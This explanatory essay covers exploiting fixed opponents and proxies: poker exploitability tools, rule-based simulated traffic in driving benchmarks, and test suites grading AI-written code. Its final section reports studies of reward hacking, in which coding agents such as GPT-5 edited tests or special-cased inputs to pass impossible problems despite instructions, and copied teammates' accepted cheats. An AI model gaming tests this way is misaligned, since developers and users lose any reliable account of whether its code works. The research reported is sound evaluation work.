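| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 3.30 |

All four programs lost at least four times as much as they would have by folding every hand. Most of the loss came from grouping different hands of cards together, not from unusual bets. LBR took 4.79 from Hyperborean 2014 using only the bets on that program's own menu, so translation played no part in that loss.

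To isolate the bet-size problem, Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every hand of cards but considered only pot-sized and all-in bets. Even with half the usual stack, it needed almost two terabytes of memory. When opponents were limited to the same bets, an exact best response won only 0.09 big blinds a hand against it, and LBR lost 0.54. When LBR could choose from 56 actions in the last two rounds, it won 2.40. Random translation reduced this only to 1.98. The program had solved the small game almost perfectly, but it did worse than folding every hand once the opponent made bets from outside that game.

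How much LBR wins depends heavily on its settings. It took 4.68 from Hyperborean 2014 when it waited until the last two rounds to use its full range of bets, but only 0.57 when it used the full range from the start. Because LBR calculates only one step ahead, it bet too much too early, and Hyperborean folded before the pot had grown. A small win for LBR is therefore weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit.

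### Learned exploiters

LBR also has a hand-written assumption that nobody bets again. Timbers and colleagues replaced this assumption with learning. Their *approximate best response* trains a neural network against one fixed policy and searches ahead from possible hidden cards, sampled with the correct probabilities. The same method works for poker, chess and Go.

In Leduc hold'em, the learned exploiter found 86% of a random player's exact exploitability when it used a neural network, and more than 99% when it stored values in a table. Another test compared it with LBR on simple hold'em strategies whose exact exploitability could be calculated. Against a player that acts at random, the learned exploiter found 99% of the possible winnings and LBR found 65%, because maximizing winnings against such a player requires planning several steps ahead. Against a player that always calls, LBR found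 99% and the learned exploiter 69%, because that player behaves exactly as LBR assumes.

The method also found a flaw in a strong Go program, a version of DeepMind's AlphaZero that Timbers and colleagues had trained. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero then passed, predicting a win, but lost because the scoring rule, like that of most computer versions of Go, counted the exploiter's dead stones. Human players would have removed those stones and given AlphaZero the game. Giving AlphaZero more search time delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. In chess, the exploiter beat an early version of the program but never learned to beat later ones, possibly because it won too rarely to learn. Such failures make the method hard to use as proof of safety. It also needs a lot of computing power. A large game took 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

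These exploiters study one known opponent at length. Exploiting an unfamiliar opponent during play is harder. In *L2E*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a network to adapt to a new opponent after a few games. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) instead gave their agent a record of all earlier hands against the current opponent. The agent trained against past versions of itself and eight hand-crafted players with fixed habits, such as raising almost every time.

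The researchers then tested the agent in Leduc hold'em against 12 hand-crafted players it had not played before. One of these mostly bets when it has no pair and mostly checks when it has one. The agent won an average of 1.16 big blinds a hand, compared with 0.53 for an equilibrium policy. Exact best responses, computed with full knowledge of each player, would have averaged 1.92, so the agent won about 60% of the maximum. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, its average fell to 0.52. The agent also came close to breaking even against the equilibrium policy, so its play had not become reckless.

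These opponents were crude, none adapted to the agent, and many were variations on the training styles. This version of Leduc hold'em also has fixed bet sizes, so the result does not concern translation. But it shows that an agent can exploit an unfamiliar scripted opponent from its behaviour alone.

### The programs still won matches

A defender of the older programs could point out that Claudico's predecessor beat every opponent in the 2014 competition, and that Claudico itself lost to the professionals by only 0.09 big blinds a hand. That loss was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Ganzfried cites challenge matches in which professionals beat each other by wider margins, of 0.14 and 0.25. A program that loses so narrowly to four of the world's best specialists would presumably beat most people.

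That is good evidence of skill against conventional opponents. Human players, Ganzfried notes, mostly use a few bet sizes between half the pot and the whole pot, where programs need translation rules least. The leading competition programs shared a basic design, so they were unlikely to expose its weaknesses in each other. The top three in 2016 finished within 0.02 big blinds a hand of each other, while LBR won more than 3 big blinds a hand from each of the two it faced. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1, although it lost more to LBR.

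Even a perfect opponent can fail to exploit large flaws. Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium policy against a learned Leduc player that was more exploitable than random play. The near-equilibrium policy won only 30% of what a best response would have won, because it plays safely and does not search for mistakes.

Unlike an ordinary opponent, LBR has access to the program's exact probabilities, so its winnings of 3 to 5 big blinds a hand are a poor forecast of what a stranger would win in a first session. They matter more when a program plays the same policy for millions of hands against opponents that learn.

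### Solving the game for the actual bet

Claudico already had a partial solution. In the last betting round, it stopped looking up replies and solved the rest of the hand from scratch, using the true pot size. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its play. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) extended the idea to unexpected bets. Each time the opponent bets an amount the program was not built for, the program builds a small new game that starts immediately after that bet and solves it during play. The new solution should leave the opponent no better off than if they had chosen a bet size the program was built for. Two versions of the method did much better than the best translation rule.

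Moravčík and colleagues went further with DeepStack, which stores no policy for the whole game. It tracks how likely it is to hold each possible hand, given its play so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. At every turn it solves a small game from the actual cards and pot, acts, and discards the solution. Early in the hand, a neural network estimates the value of positions beyond the current round. This reduces each problem to about 10^7 decision points, which one graphics card solves in under five seconds.

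DeepStack still considers only a short list of actions when it looks ahead: fold, call, two or three bet sizes, and all-in. The list only approximates future bets, but once the opponent has bet, DeepStack starts its next calculation from the correct pot. Using a short list invalidates the method's formal guarantee, so its safety in practice has to be tested by experiment. The approach also depends on having the complete rules of the game, which let a program work out the consequences of a bet that nobody has made before.

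DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 0.49 big blinds a hand over 44,852 hands. Local best response (LBR), a method for exploiting poker programs, lost to DeepStack in every setting. Those losses alone would prove little, since LBR also lost to the two-terabyte program when limited to the bet sizes that program was built for. But with 56 actions available, LBR won 2.40 big blinds a hand from the two-terabyte program and lost 0.78 a hand to DeepStack. By 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* described methods based on a reduced game as mostly obsolete.

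## Simulated drivers and pedestrians that follow fixed rules

DeepStack can work out a reply to an unfamiliar bet because poker has complete rules, but nobody has such rules for how drivers and pedestrians respond to one another. Developers of driving software therefore write simplified rules, then train or test a *planner*, the part of the software that decides where the car goes and how fast, among simulated road users that follow those rules.

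In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) cite the cost and risk of real driving as the reasons to simulate it. Simulation is also fast. Their simulator, Waymax, runs 44,000 recorded scenes, or roughly 100 hours of driving, in under two minutes on a machine with eight graphics cards. But the results are useful only if a planner that does well in simulation also does well on the road, and that depends heavily on how the simulated road users behave.

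### Recorded traffic and rule-based traffic

Most of these simulators start from recordings of real traffic. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, draws on 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each test starts from a recorded scene, and the planner then takes over the car that made the recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to move the other road users.

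The simulator can replay the recording, so that every other vehicle repeats exactly what it did in reality. The replay is nearly perfect as long as the planner drives as the human did. If the planner brakes where the human kept going, the car behind drives into it.

The alternative is to let the other vehicles react. In nuPlan they start with their recorded positions and speeds, follow the centre line of their lane, and adjust their speed by a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). This prevents many false collisions and lets scenes run longer before they become unrealistic. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues found such road users often uncooperative and therefore hard to model.

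Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, call recorded traffic "excessively aggressive" and rule-based traffic "unrealistically passive".

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The formula comes from research on traffic jams. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, studied about 100 breakdowns of traffic flow on German motorways. They gave the model only the flow and speed of traffic at the two ends of a stretch of road, up to 13 km long, and it reproduced the general pattern of the jams in between. They considered a single lane and left out lane changes. Each car's acceleration is

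acceleration = a[1 − (v/v0)^4 − (s*/s)^2]

with

s* = s0 + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap to the vehicle in front, and Δv is how fast that gap is closing. The rest are settings: the driver's preferred speed v0 on an empty road, the maximum acceleration a, a comfortable braking rate b, the gap s0 between stopped cars, and the time T the driver likes to stay behind the car in front. Together they determine s*, the gap the driver wants at that moment. On an empty road, the last term of the first formula vanishes, and the car accelerates until it reaches v0. In traffic, that term grows quickly once the gap falls below s*.

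Suppose a = 1 m/s², v0 = 15 m/s, T = 1.5 s and s0 = 2 m, and both cars are travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The gap isn't closing, so s* = 2 + 10 × 1.5 = 17 m.

- At a gap of 20 m, the acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − (17/20)², or about +0.1 m/s². The car speeds up very slightly.
- If another car cuts in 6 m ahead, it is 1 − 0.20 − (17/6)², or about −7.2 m/s². The car makes an emergency stop.

Fu and colleagues treat anything above 6 m/s² in Waymax as unrealistic because that is roughly the maximum they found in the driving of the cars that made their recordings. The simulated driver in the example immediately brakes harder than that.

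The formula is designed to overreact when a car needs to brake harder than b. A car that approaches a standing obstacle at speed v from a distance s has to brake at v²/(2s) to stop in time. Apart from smaller terms, the model brakes at the square of this rate divided by b. With b = 2 m/s², a car that needs to brake at 1 m/s² starts at only 0.5 m/s², while one that needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8 m/s² and soon has the situation under control. Treiber and colleagues list freedom from accidents among the model's advantages. It is an advantage for studying traffic jams, but someone testing a planner is partly looking for accidents.

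The same cut-in would endanger a human driver, who needs time to notice and respond. Suppose the car that cut in brakes hard, and the driver behind brakes equally hard but one second later. At 10 m/s, the second car travels 10 m in that second, more than the 6 m gap, so it hits the first. The simulated driver starts to widen the gap as soon as the other car appears, because its formula uses the exact gap and speeds without delay. It also never steers, so it can't swerve into the next lane and cause an accident there.

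nuPlan's score would not reveal the cut-in either. It combines four averaged measures, for safety margin, progress, speed limits and passenger comfort, and multiplies the result by penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side and making no progress. The safety margin is a time to collision, which is usually the gap divided by the closing speed. When two cars travel at the same speed, they will never collide by this measure, however close they are. Nothing in the score counts how hard other drivers had to brake.

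Other researchers have explicitly excluded such braking from their measure of success. *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a learned policy for joining a motorway among IDM cars. It defines a successful merge as one with no stop or collision, "regardless of braking by the main-road vehicles". The cut-in at 6 m would count as a success under this definition. A simulator already computes every car's braking at every step, so including it in the score would take little extra work.

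### Training among drivers who always stop

If planners can cut in without consequence, reinforcement learning may teach them to do it. Fu and colleagues trained one policy among recorded traffic and another among IDM cars, then tested both in each kind of traffic. The reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

| Training traffic | Tested in recorded traffic | Tested in IDM traffic |
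|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| IDM | 25.15% | 6.50% |

The policy trained among IDM cars looked acceptable in familiar traffic, but it collided almost four times as often in recorded traffic. Fu and colleagues believe it had exploited the IDM cars, which stopped for it and so gave it little incentive to learn to avoid collisions itself.

Recorded cars can't get out of the way, so some of those crashes might have happened to any policy that drove differently from the human. But the policy trained in recorded traffic faced the same cars and crashed in only 8.67% of runs, so the cars' inability to react explains at most about a third of the 25%. That policy also crashed less often among the IDM cars. Training with accommodating drivers apparently didn't produce the better policy even for driving among them, though this smaller difference rests on three training runs of each kind.

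The two policies were simple baselines that drove much further than the human had in the same time, in some cases more than twice as far, so their collision rates don't indicate how commercial software would perform. Comparing them is still informative because they differed only in their training traffic. The policy exploited the simulated drivers during training, and the same drivers made the simulator's evaluation of it inaccurate during testing.

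Rule-based traffic can also be unfair to planners that learned by imitating people. According to *CaRL* (2025), such planners score between 85 and 90 out of 100 in nuPlan's recorded traffic but have difficulty adapting to IDM traffic, which was not part of their training. The paper's own planner, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 in recorded traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic. *DriveMLP* (2026) still reports that imitation-trained planners get substantially worse when IDM cars replace recorded ones, a change it describes as mild.

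### How learned drivers reversed a ranking

The best-known planner for nuPlan is itself built on the Intelligent Driver Model. Dauner and colleagues' PDM-Closed works as follows:

1. It predicts that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
2. It proposes 15 paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. The IDM formula sets the speed along each path.
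3. It simulates each path for four seconds and scores it with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own.
4. It drives the path with the best score, or brakes hard if even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds.

PDM-Closed scored 92 in IDM traffic and 93 in recorded traffic, while the best learned planner in the same comparison scored 72 and 73. A hybrid version, which added learned long-range forecasts but drove the same way, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

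Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that planners based on IDM might have an unfair advantage in traffic simulated with the same assumptions. The plain IDM planner they tested scored 0.76 out of 1 in IDM traffic and 0.73 in recorded traffic, which suggests that any advantage was small. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because recorded traffic is unrealistic in a different way.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the IDM cars with learned ones. These cars follow paths from a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until plausible paths remain. The model was trained on recordings of real traffic and updates the paths ten times a second. To save computing time and limit errors, it controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, based on their distance, direction and relative speed. The others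 follow their recorded paths.

The table shows the scores on nuPlan's set of hard scenes, out of 100.

| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| Replay of the human driver | Recording | 68.80 | 85.85 |

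PDM-Closed led Diffusion-Planner by more than six points in IDM traffic but trailed it by more than eight in learned traffic. On a random selection of scenes, PDM-Closed fell slightly to 90.62 and Diffusion-Planner rose to 88.46, which narrowed the gap but left PDM-Closed ahead. The choice of simulated drivers evidently matters most in difficult situations.

In learned traffic, PDM-Closed avoided a score of zero in 81% of the hard scenes, almost as often as Diffusion-Planner, which did so in 84%. But PDM-Closed scored above half marks on every core measure, such as safety, comfort and efficiency, in only 47% of scenes, compared with 65% for Diffusion-Planner.

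The recorded human's score suggests that much of the problem lay with the IDM cars. In IDM traffic, the path a real person had driven scored 68.80, more than six points below PDM-Closed. A replayed path can't adjust to other cars, so it scores well only if they behave much as they did in reality, which the learned cars evidently did more often than the IDM cars.

Peng and colleagues compare IDM cars with learned ones at a junction. One IDM car keeps strictly to the centre of its lane and drives into the tested car's path, while the learned car adjusts its turn slightly to make room. Another IDM car, coming from the right, always takes priority and doesn't respond to the tested car. The learned version gives way, as the researchers would expect a human to do there.

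This is compatible with Dauner and colleagues' description of IDM traffic as passive, despite seeming to contradict it. Both follow from the same formula, which responds only to the vehicle directly in front. An IDM car brakes for anything that has already entered its lane but does not respond to a car still approaching from the side. A planner can therefore succeed by forcing its way in, while one that relies on the small concessions people make at junctions will get none.

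The change in how the other cars behave probably explains much of the reversal. PDM-Closed predicts that other cars will continue as they are and doesn't count on them to make room, which works well when they stay on their centre lines. Learned planners have learned human habits from recordings, and in nuPlan-R the other cars have those habits too. When those cars change lanes, cut in or make room, PDM-Closed's simple forecasts are more often wrong.

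The new benchmark may favour planners that resemble its simulated traffic, just as the old one did. Diffusion-Planner and nuPlan-R's traffic are both diffusion models that imitate human driving. Their shared design can't fully explain the gains, because PlanTF isn't a diffusion model and it gained 13 points, almost twice as much as Diffusion-Planner. PlanTF also learned by imitation, but learning from human drivers doesn't guarantee an improvement, since RasterModel is a learned planner too and did worse on the new benchmark.

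The scoring rules are another possible cause. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues tested a rule-based controller on 150 scenes in Waymax in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). On 16 rules about safety and traffic law, it averaged within 0.05 percentage points of the recorded human driver. On two rules that measure how closely a car follows the human's recorded path, it was about ten points worse. They argue that as simulated traffic becomes more reactive, the human's path becomes harder to follow, and planners lose points for departing from it even if they drive well.

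They offer this as a partial explanation for the results of nuPlan-R and a 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues. That study also replaced IDM with learned drivers, and found that testing in IDM traffic had overestimated planners and distorted their ranking. The explanation fits nuPlan-R poorly, because the human's path became easier to follow when learned cars replaced the IDM cars, and its score rose by 17 points. nuPlan's score for reactive traffic also depends little on the human's path, which it uses mainly to measure how much progress the car makes along the same route.

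### Pedestrians who make half the move

Simulated pedestrians need a different rule, since they don't walk in lanes. A common choice is Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), which Michalski and colleagues used to move the units in SMAClite. ORCA treats each person as a disc and repeats four steps:

1. For each neighbour, it works out which relative velocities would make the two discs touch within a set time.
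2. If the current relative velocity is one of these, it finds the smallest change, u, that would prevent the collision.
3. It assigns half of this change to the person, on the assumption that the neighbour uses the same rule and will make the other half. For a wall, the person makes the whole change.
4. Each neighbour thus rules out some velocities. From those that remain, the person takes the one closest to the velocity they would prefer.

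In symbols, a person with velocity v_A may choose any velocity w for which

(w − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

where n is the direction that leads most directly out of the set of colliding velocities. In a dense crowd there may be no velocity that satisfies every neighbour, and the algorithm then picks the one that breaks these limits least.

The factor of one half is based on the assumption that the other party will make the other half of the correction. This works well when everyone follows the same rule. If two people walking towards each other need to move apart sideways at 0.4 m/s to avoid a collision, each contributes 0.2 m/s and they pass without touching.

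Suppose that one of them is a robot that keeps going straight. The person first contributes 0.2 m/s, which leaves 0.2 m/s missing. At each later update, the person adds half of what is still missing, so their share rises to 0.3, 0.35 and then 0.375 m/s. After four updates, they have made 94% of the move alone. In practice, the person falls somewhat further behind, because the necessary change grows as the two get closer. But simulators usually recalculate several times a second, so the person can often still get out of the way.

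If the people in a simulated crowd always clear a path in time, a robot that is rewarded for reaching its destination quickly and penalized for collisions does best by going straight ahead. A real pedestrian may be looking at a phone, carrying a child or unable to move quickly, and the robot will have learned nothing about how to respond.

One remedy is to make the robot invisible to the simulated people. They still avoid one another but not the robot, so it has to do all the avoiding. This resembles recorded traffic, where no one reacts to the tested car, and Fu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that such training leads to more careful behaviour.

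But the simulated people now behave unrealistically in the opposite way, since they walk straight into a robot that any real person would see. In a dense crowd, the robot may have no way to avoid a collision. It also never learns that people make room, so it may take long detours or stand still where someone would have let it through if it had moved forward slightly.

A middle course is to vary the share of the avoiding that each simulated person does, from none to all of it, so that a robot can't rely on a fixed share. This may not fully solve the problem, since in StarCraft experiments by Kim and colleagues, training against a variety of scripts only partly helped agents against scripts they had not met.

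### Learned road users in unfamiliar situations

Learned road users avoid some of these problems because nobody has to specify how people share the work of avoiding each other. Peng and colleagues compared several kinds of simulated traffic with recorded traffic, using Diffusion-Planner to drive the tested car.

| Traffic | Vehicles leaving the road | Collisions among other vehicles | Collisions with the tested car |
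|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 4.36% | 0.40% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 0% | 0.17% | 2.33% |
| nuPlan-R's learned drivers | 4.79% | 0.44% | 1.45% |
| Diffusion model without step-by-step updates | 10.18% | 0.68% | 8.92% |

IDM cars never left the road and rarely hit each other, but they collided with the tested car more often than recorded cars did. nuPlan-R's drivers came close to the recordings on all three measures, including the imperfections, and their paths were almost as varied as real ones. Learned traffic isn't always better, though. The model in the last row also learned from real driving, but it hit the tested car almost four times as often as IDM cars did because it did not update its plans at every step.

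Learned drivers are weakest when the tested car does something that the human in the recordings did not do. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) gives an example with TrafficBots V1.5, a learned traffic model. In the original recording, the recording car stopped at a junction when the light turned yellow. When the model controlled every car, it had that car drive through without slowing down. When the researchers made the car stop as it really had, the simulated car behind did not react and ran into it, whereas an IDM car would have braked.

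Part of the cause is the way researchers usually evaluate these models. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a leading benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the model controls the tested car as well as the other traffic. The model can then make all road users avoid one another, and it scores well by staying close to the recording. In practice, a separate program controls the tested car and may do something the model didn't predict. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) concludes that imitation-trained drivers may match recorded driving overall but still fail to respond plausibly to interventions.

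Zhang and colleagues built a test for this weakness. They used a planner to generate paths that differed from the recorded ones, filtered out those that were physically impossible or left the road, and checked the rest by hand. In the resulting 2,636 scenes, the tested car's direction, position or speed differs from the original. If the other vehicles repeat the recording, at least one collides with the tested car in 83% of the scenes and comes within half a second of a collision in 98%. The other vehicles could avoid all the selected conflicts by driving reasonably. The benchmark counts a collision with the tested car against a simulated driver only if that driver was at fault.

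Rule-based drivers are more dependable than learned ones in one respect, because anyone can use the IDM formula to calculate how the driver will respond to any gap and speed. There is little reason to trust a learned model's predictions far from its training data. Small errors can also accumulate, since each predicted position is the starting point for the next prediction.

Some rule-based drivers are less cautious than IDM. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most of the planner's failures came from aggressive rule-based cars. Some appeared right behind the tested car at much higher speed and did not brake hard enough, and others cut in with too little room. The planner received only a single snapshot of the scene at a time, which made these cars harder to anticipate, but the paper describes the collisions as largely unavoidable. Blaming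 the planner for such crashes would misjudge it because of a flaw in the simulated traffic.

Planners may also be able to exploit learned drivers. Once training ends, a learned driver's policy is as fixed as a script, and a planner that trains among such drivers for millions of runs can find their errors, just as learners find those of scripted game opponents. More recordings of human traffic would help only partly, because they contain few reactions to things that human drivers don't do. The most relevant data would show people reacting to the planner itself, and collecting it requires the planner to drive among them, as robotaxis do on public roads.

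Until such data exist, developers can compare results across several kinds of traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner among recorded cars, IDM cars and learned cars based on a model called SMART. A planner that forces its way in may do well among IDM cars but should crash among recorded ones, as Fu and colleagues' policy did. Testing among learned cars is useful too, because PDM-Closed fell behind there even though its scores among recorded and IDM cars were within a point of each other.

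## Automated tests that grade code written by AI

Testing a planner in simulated traffic gives misleading results when the other cars don't behave like real drivers. Software developers face a similar problem when they use programs to test other programs. A *test suite* is a collection of short programs that each run part of the software on a chosen input and check the result. If every test passes, developers usually treat the software as working.

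A test suite is therefore a rule-based monitor that uses a few checks as a proxy for whether the whole program works. It relies on the code's author trying to solve the problem, and in roughly the way the test writer expected. Human programmers mostly did so, and their colleagues often read the code as well. *SpecBench* (2026) points out that AI agents now produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the main check. Test suites also rank AI models in benchmarks and supply the reward in training.

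### Three checks for a sorting function

Suppose the task is to write a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and the suite has three checks:

- [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3].
- [2, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 2].
- An empty list should stay empty.

One wrong program goes through the list once, from left to right, and swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order. It passes all three checks but turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3]. A programmer could easily write it by mistake. Another wrong program stores the three expected answers and leaves every other list unsorted. It also passes all three checks, though nobody would write it by mistake.

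Suppose the checks examine the original list after the function has run. A correct program that leaves the original alone and returns a sorted copy fails the first two checks. The task description doesn't specify whether to sort the original list or return a sorted copy, and the test writer happened to have only one in mind. Both approaches are normal, and Python has a built-in command for each.

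A test suite can misjudge code by passing a wrong program (a *false acceptance*) or failing a correct one (a *false rejection*). An agent that seeks out false acceptances exploits the suite.

### Correct programs that fail

The best evidence on false rejection comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a bug report or feature request with the tests that accompanied the human solution. The model receives the report or request and the old code, but not the tests. Its change has to pass the tests for the new behaviour without failing any test that the old code passed. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to remove unfair ones.

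OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many unfair tests remained. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other flaws.

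One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. Its tests load a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A program that handles annotations correctly but has a different name for its helper fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another problem, the human programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function in one change. The tests check all three fixes, though the description mentions only one of the faults.

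The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit left 362 problems unchecked. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found a lower rate in a different sample. Project maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of those problems. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and OpenAI had audited the problems most likely to have faulty tests.

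Such faults matter more as models improve. The best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. A model that solved everything except those 82 problems would score about 84%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could sometimes reproduce the human solution or details of the problem's exact wording. Remembering the solution helps most when the tests contain unstated requirements, because a model that solves the problem from scratch can still fail them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for,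 and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks are drawn from project histories in a similar way. It withdrew that recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by humans found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers found 34.1% broken. Most of these tasks had overly strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions. The agents identified tests that accept incomplete solutions as the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%.

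Even so, the best score had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, the top model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of those passes. For the rest, the model presumably guessed the unstated requirements or had learned them in training.

OpenAI attributes the faults to how the tests were written. People wrote them to check one particular change, often after long discussions with the project's maintainers, and had no reason to allow for other solutions because the one they were testing already existed.

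### Wrong programs that pass

False acceptances are harder to count, because a wrong program that passes looks like a success. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got around this by creating problems that no honest program can pass. They took 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter programming puzzles from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, then altered the tests to contradict the descriptions. Each problem has two versions:

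- In the one-off version, one expected answer is wrong. If the correct value of f(2) is 4, the test expects 5.
- In the conflicting version, the suite expects both 4 and 5.

For the SWE-bench problems, the researchers discarded any altered test that the human solution or the unchanged code could still pass. In the main experiments, they told agents to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes has therefore violated its instructions. The researchers call this cheating, and it is an example of *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the score's designer did not intend.

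GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some agents changed the tests, while others wrote programs that handled the tested situations as special cases. Agents cheated more often on problems whose original versions were easy, possibly because an agent has to understand a complicated program before it can even take a shortcut.

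Zhong and colleagues also measured how the rate of cheating depends on the conditions.

| Change in conditions | Problems | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles, conflicting | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench, conflicting | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and alert a human | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
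| Option to stop and alert a human | SWE-bench, conflicting | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Stricter wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles but made little difference on the larger problems. Giving OpenAI's models a formal way to abandon the larger problems worked much better than stricter wording, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models vary just as widely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code aimed at passing it. Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too.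 Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents can't pass an impossible problem honestly, so these rates don't show how often they cheat when honest work would earn some credit. *BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to testing this, using machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that agents can ignore. Judges reviewed the final solutions and reported reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% across task types, and prompting the agents to produce valid solutions lowered it by only about six percentage points. Some of these verdicts depend on what the judges counted as reward hacking, whereas a pass on an impossible problem is unambiguous.

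### How training turns a rare error into a habit

When a test suite supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its attempts, cheating always passes, and honest attempts pass half the time. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of cheating, which start at 1 to 99, double every round. After seven rounds they are 128 to 99, so the agent cheats in more than half its attempts. After ten rounds it cheats in about 91%.

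Real training is less regular, but it reinforces cheating more strongly when a faulty test rejects every correct solution, because only cheating then earns a reward. Even rare cheating can be reinforced this way. An agent that cheats 1% of the time has a 47% chance of cheating at least once in 64 attempts.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding problems with exploitable graders. Two had already gone through "character training", which was meant to instil rules or values. In later tests on impossible problems from outside the training set, the character training did not prevent cheating.

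Something similar can happen within a single run, without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on a series of text games that contained an exploitable flaw, and gave them a memory of earlier games. Three models often needed several games to discover the flaw, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it.

In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the increase disappeared with the conversation. Starting a new conversation doesn't remove a habit learned in training, because that habit is part of the model itself.

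### Whose fault is it?

One view is that the agent is to blame. Zhong and colleagues and Vaid both explicitly forbade cheating, and an agent could always submit an honest program and point out the faulty test, as Claude Opus 5.5 did every time.

The opposing view is that developers reward agents for passing tests, so they should expect agents to pass them. An instruction to ignore a faulty test competes with every other signal of what counts as success. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included the sentence about accepted code, compared with 4 of 68 agents that received an empty team record without that sentence. Both groups had the same ban on cheating.

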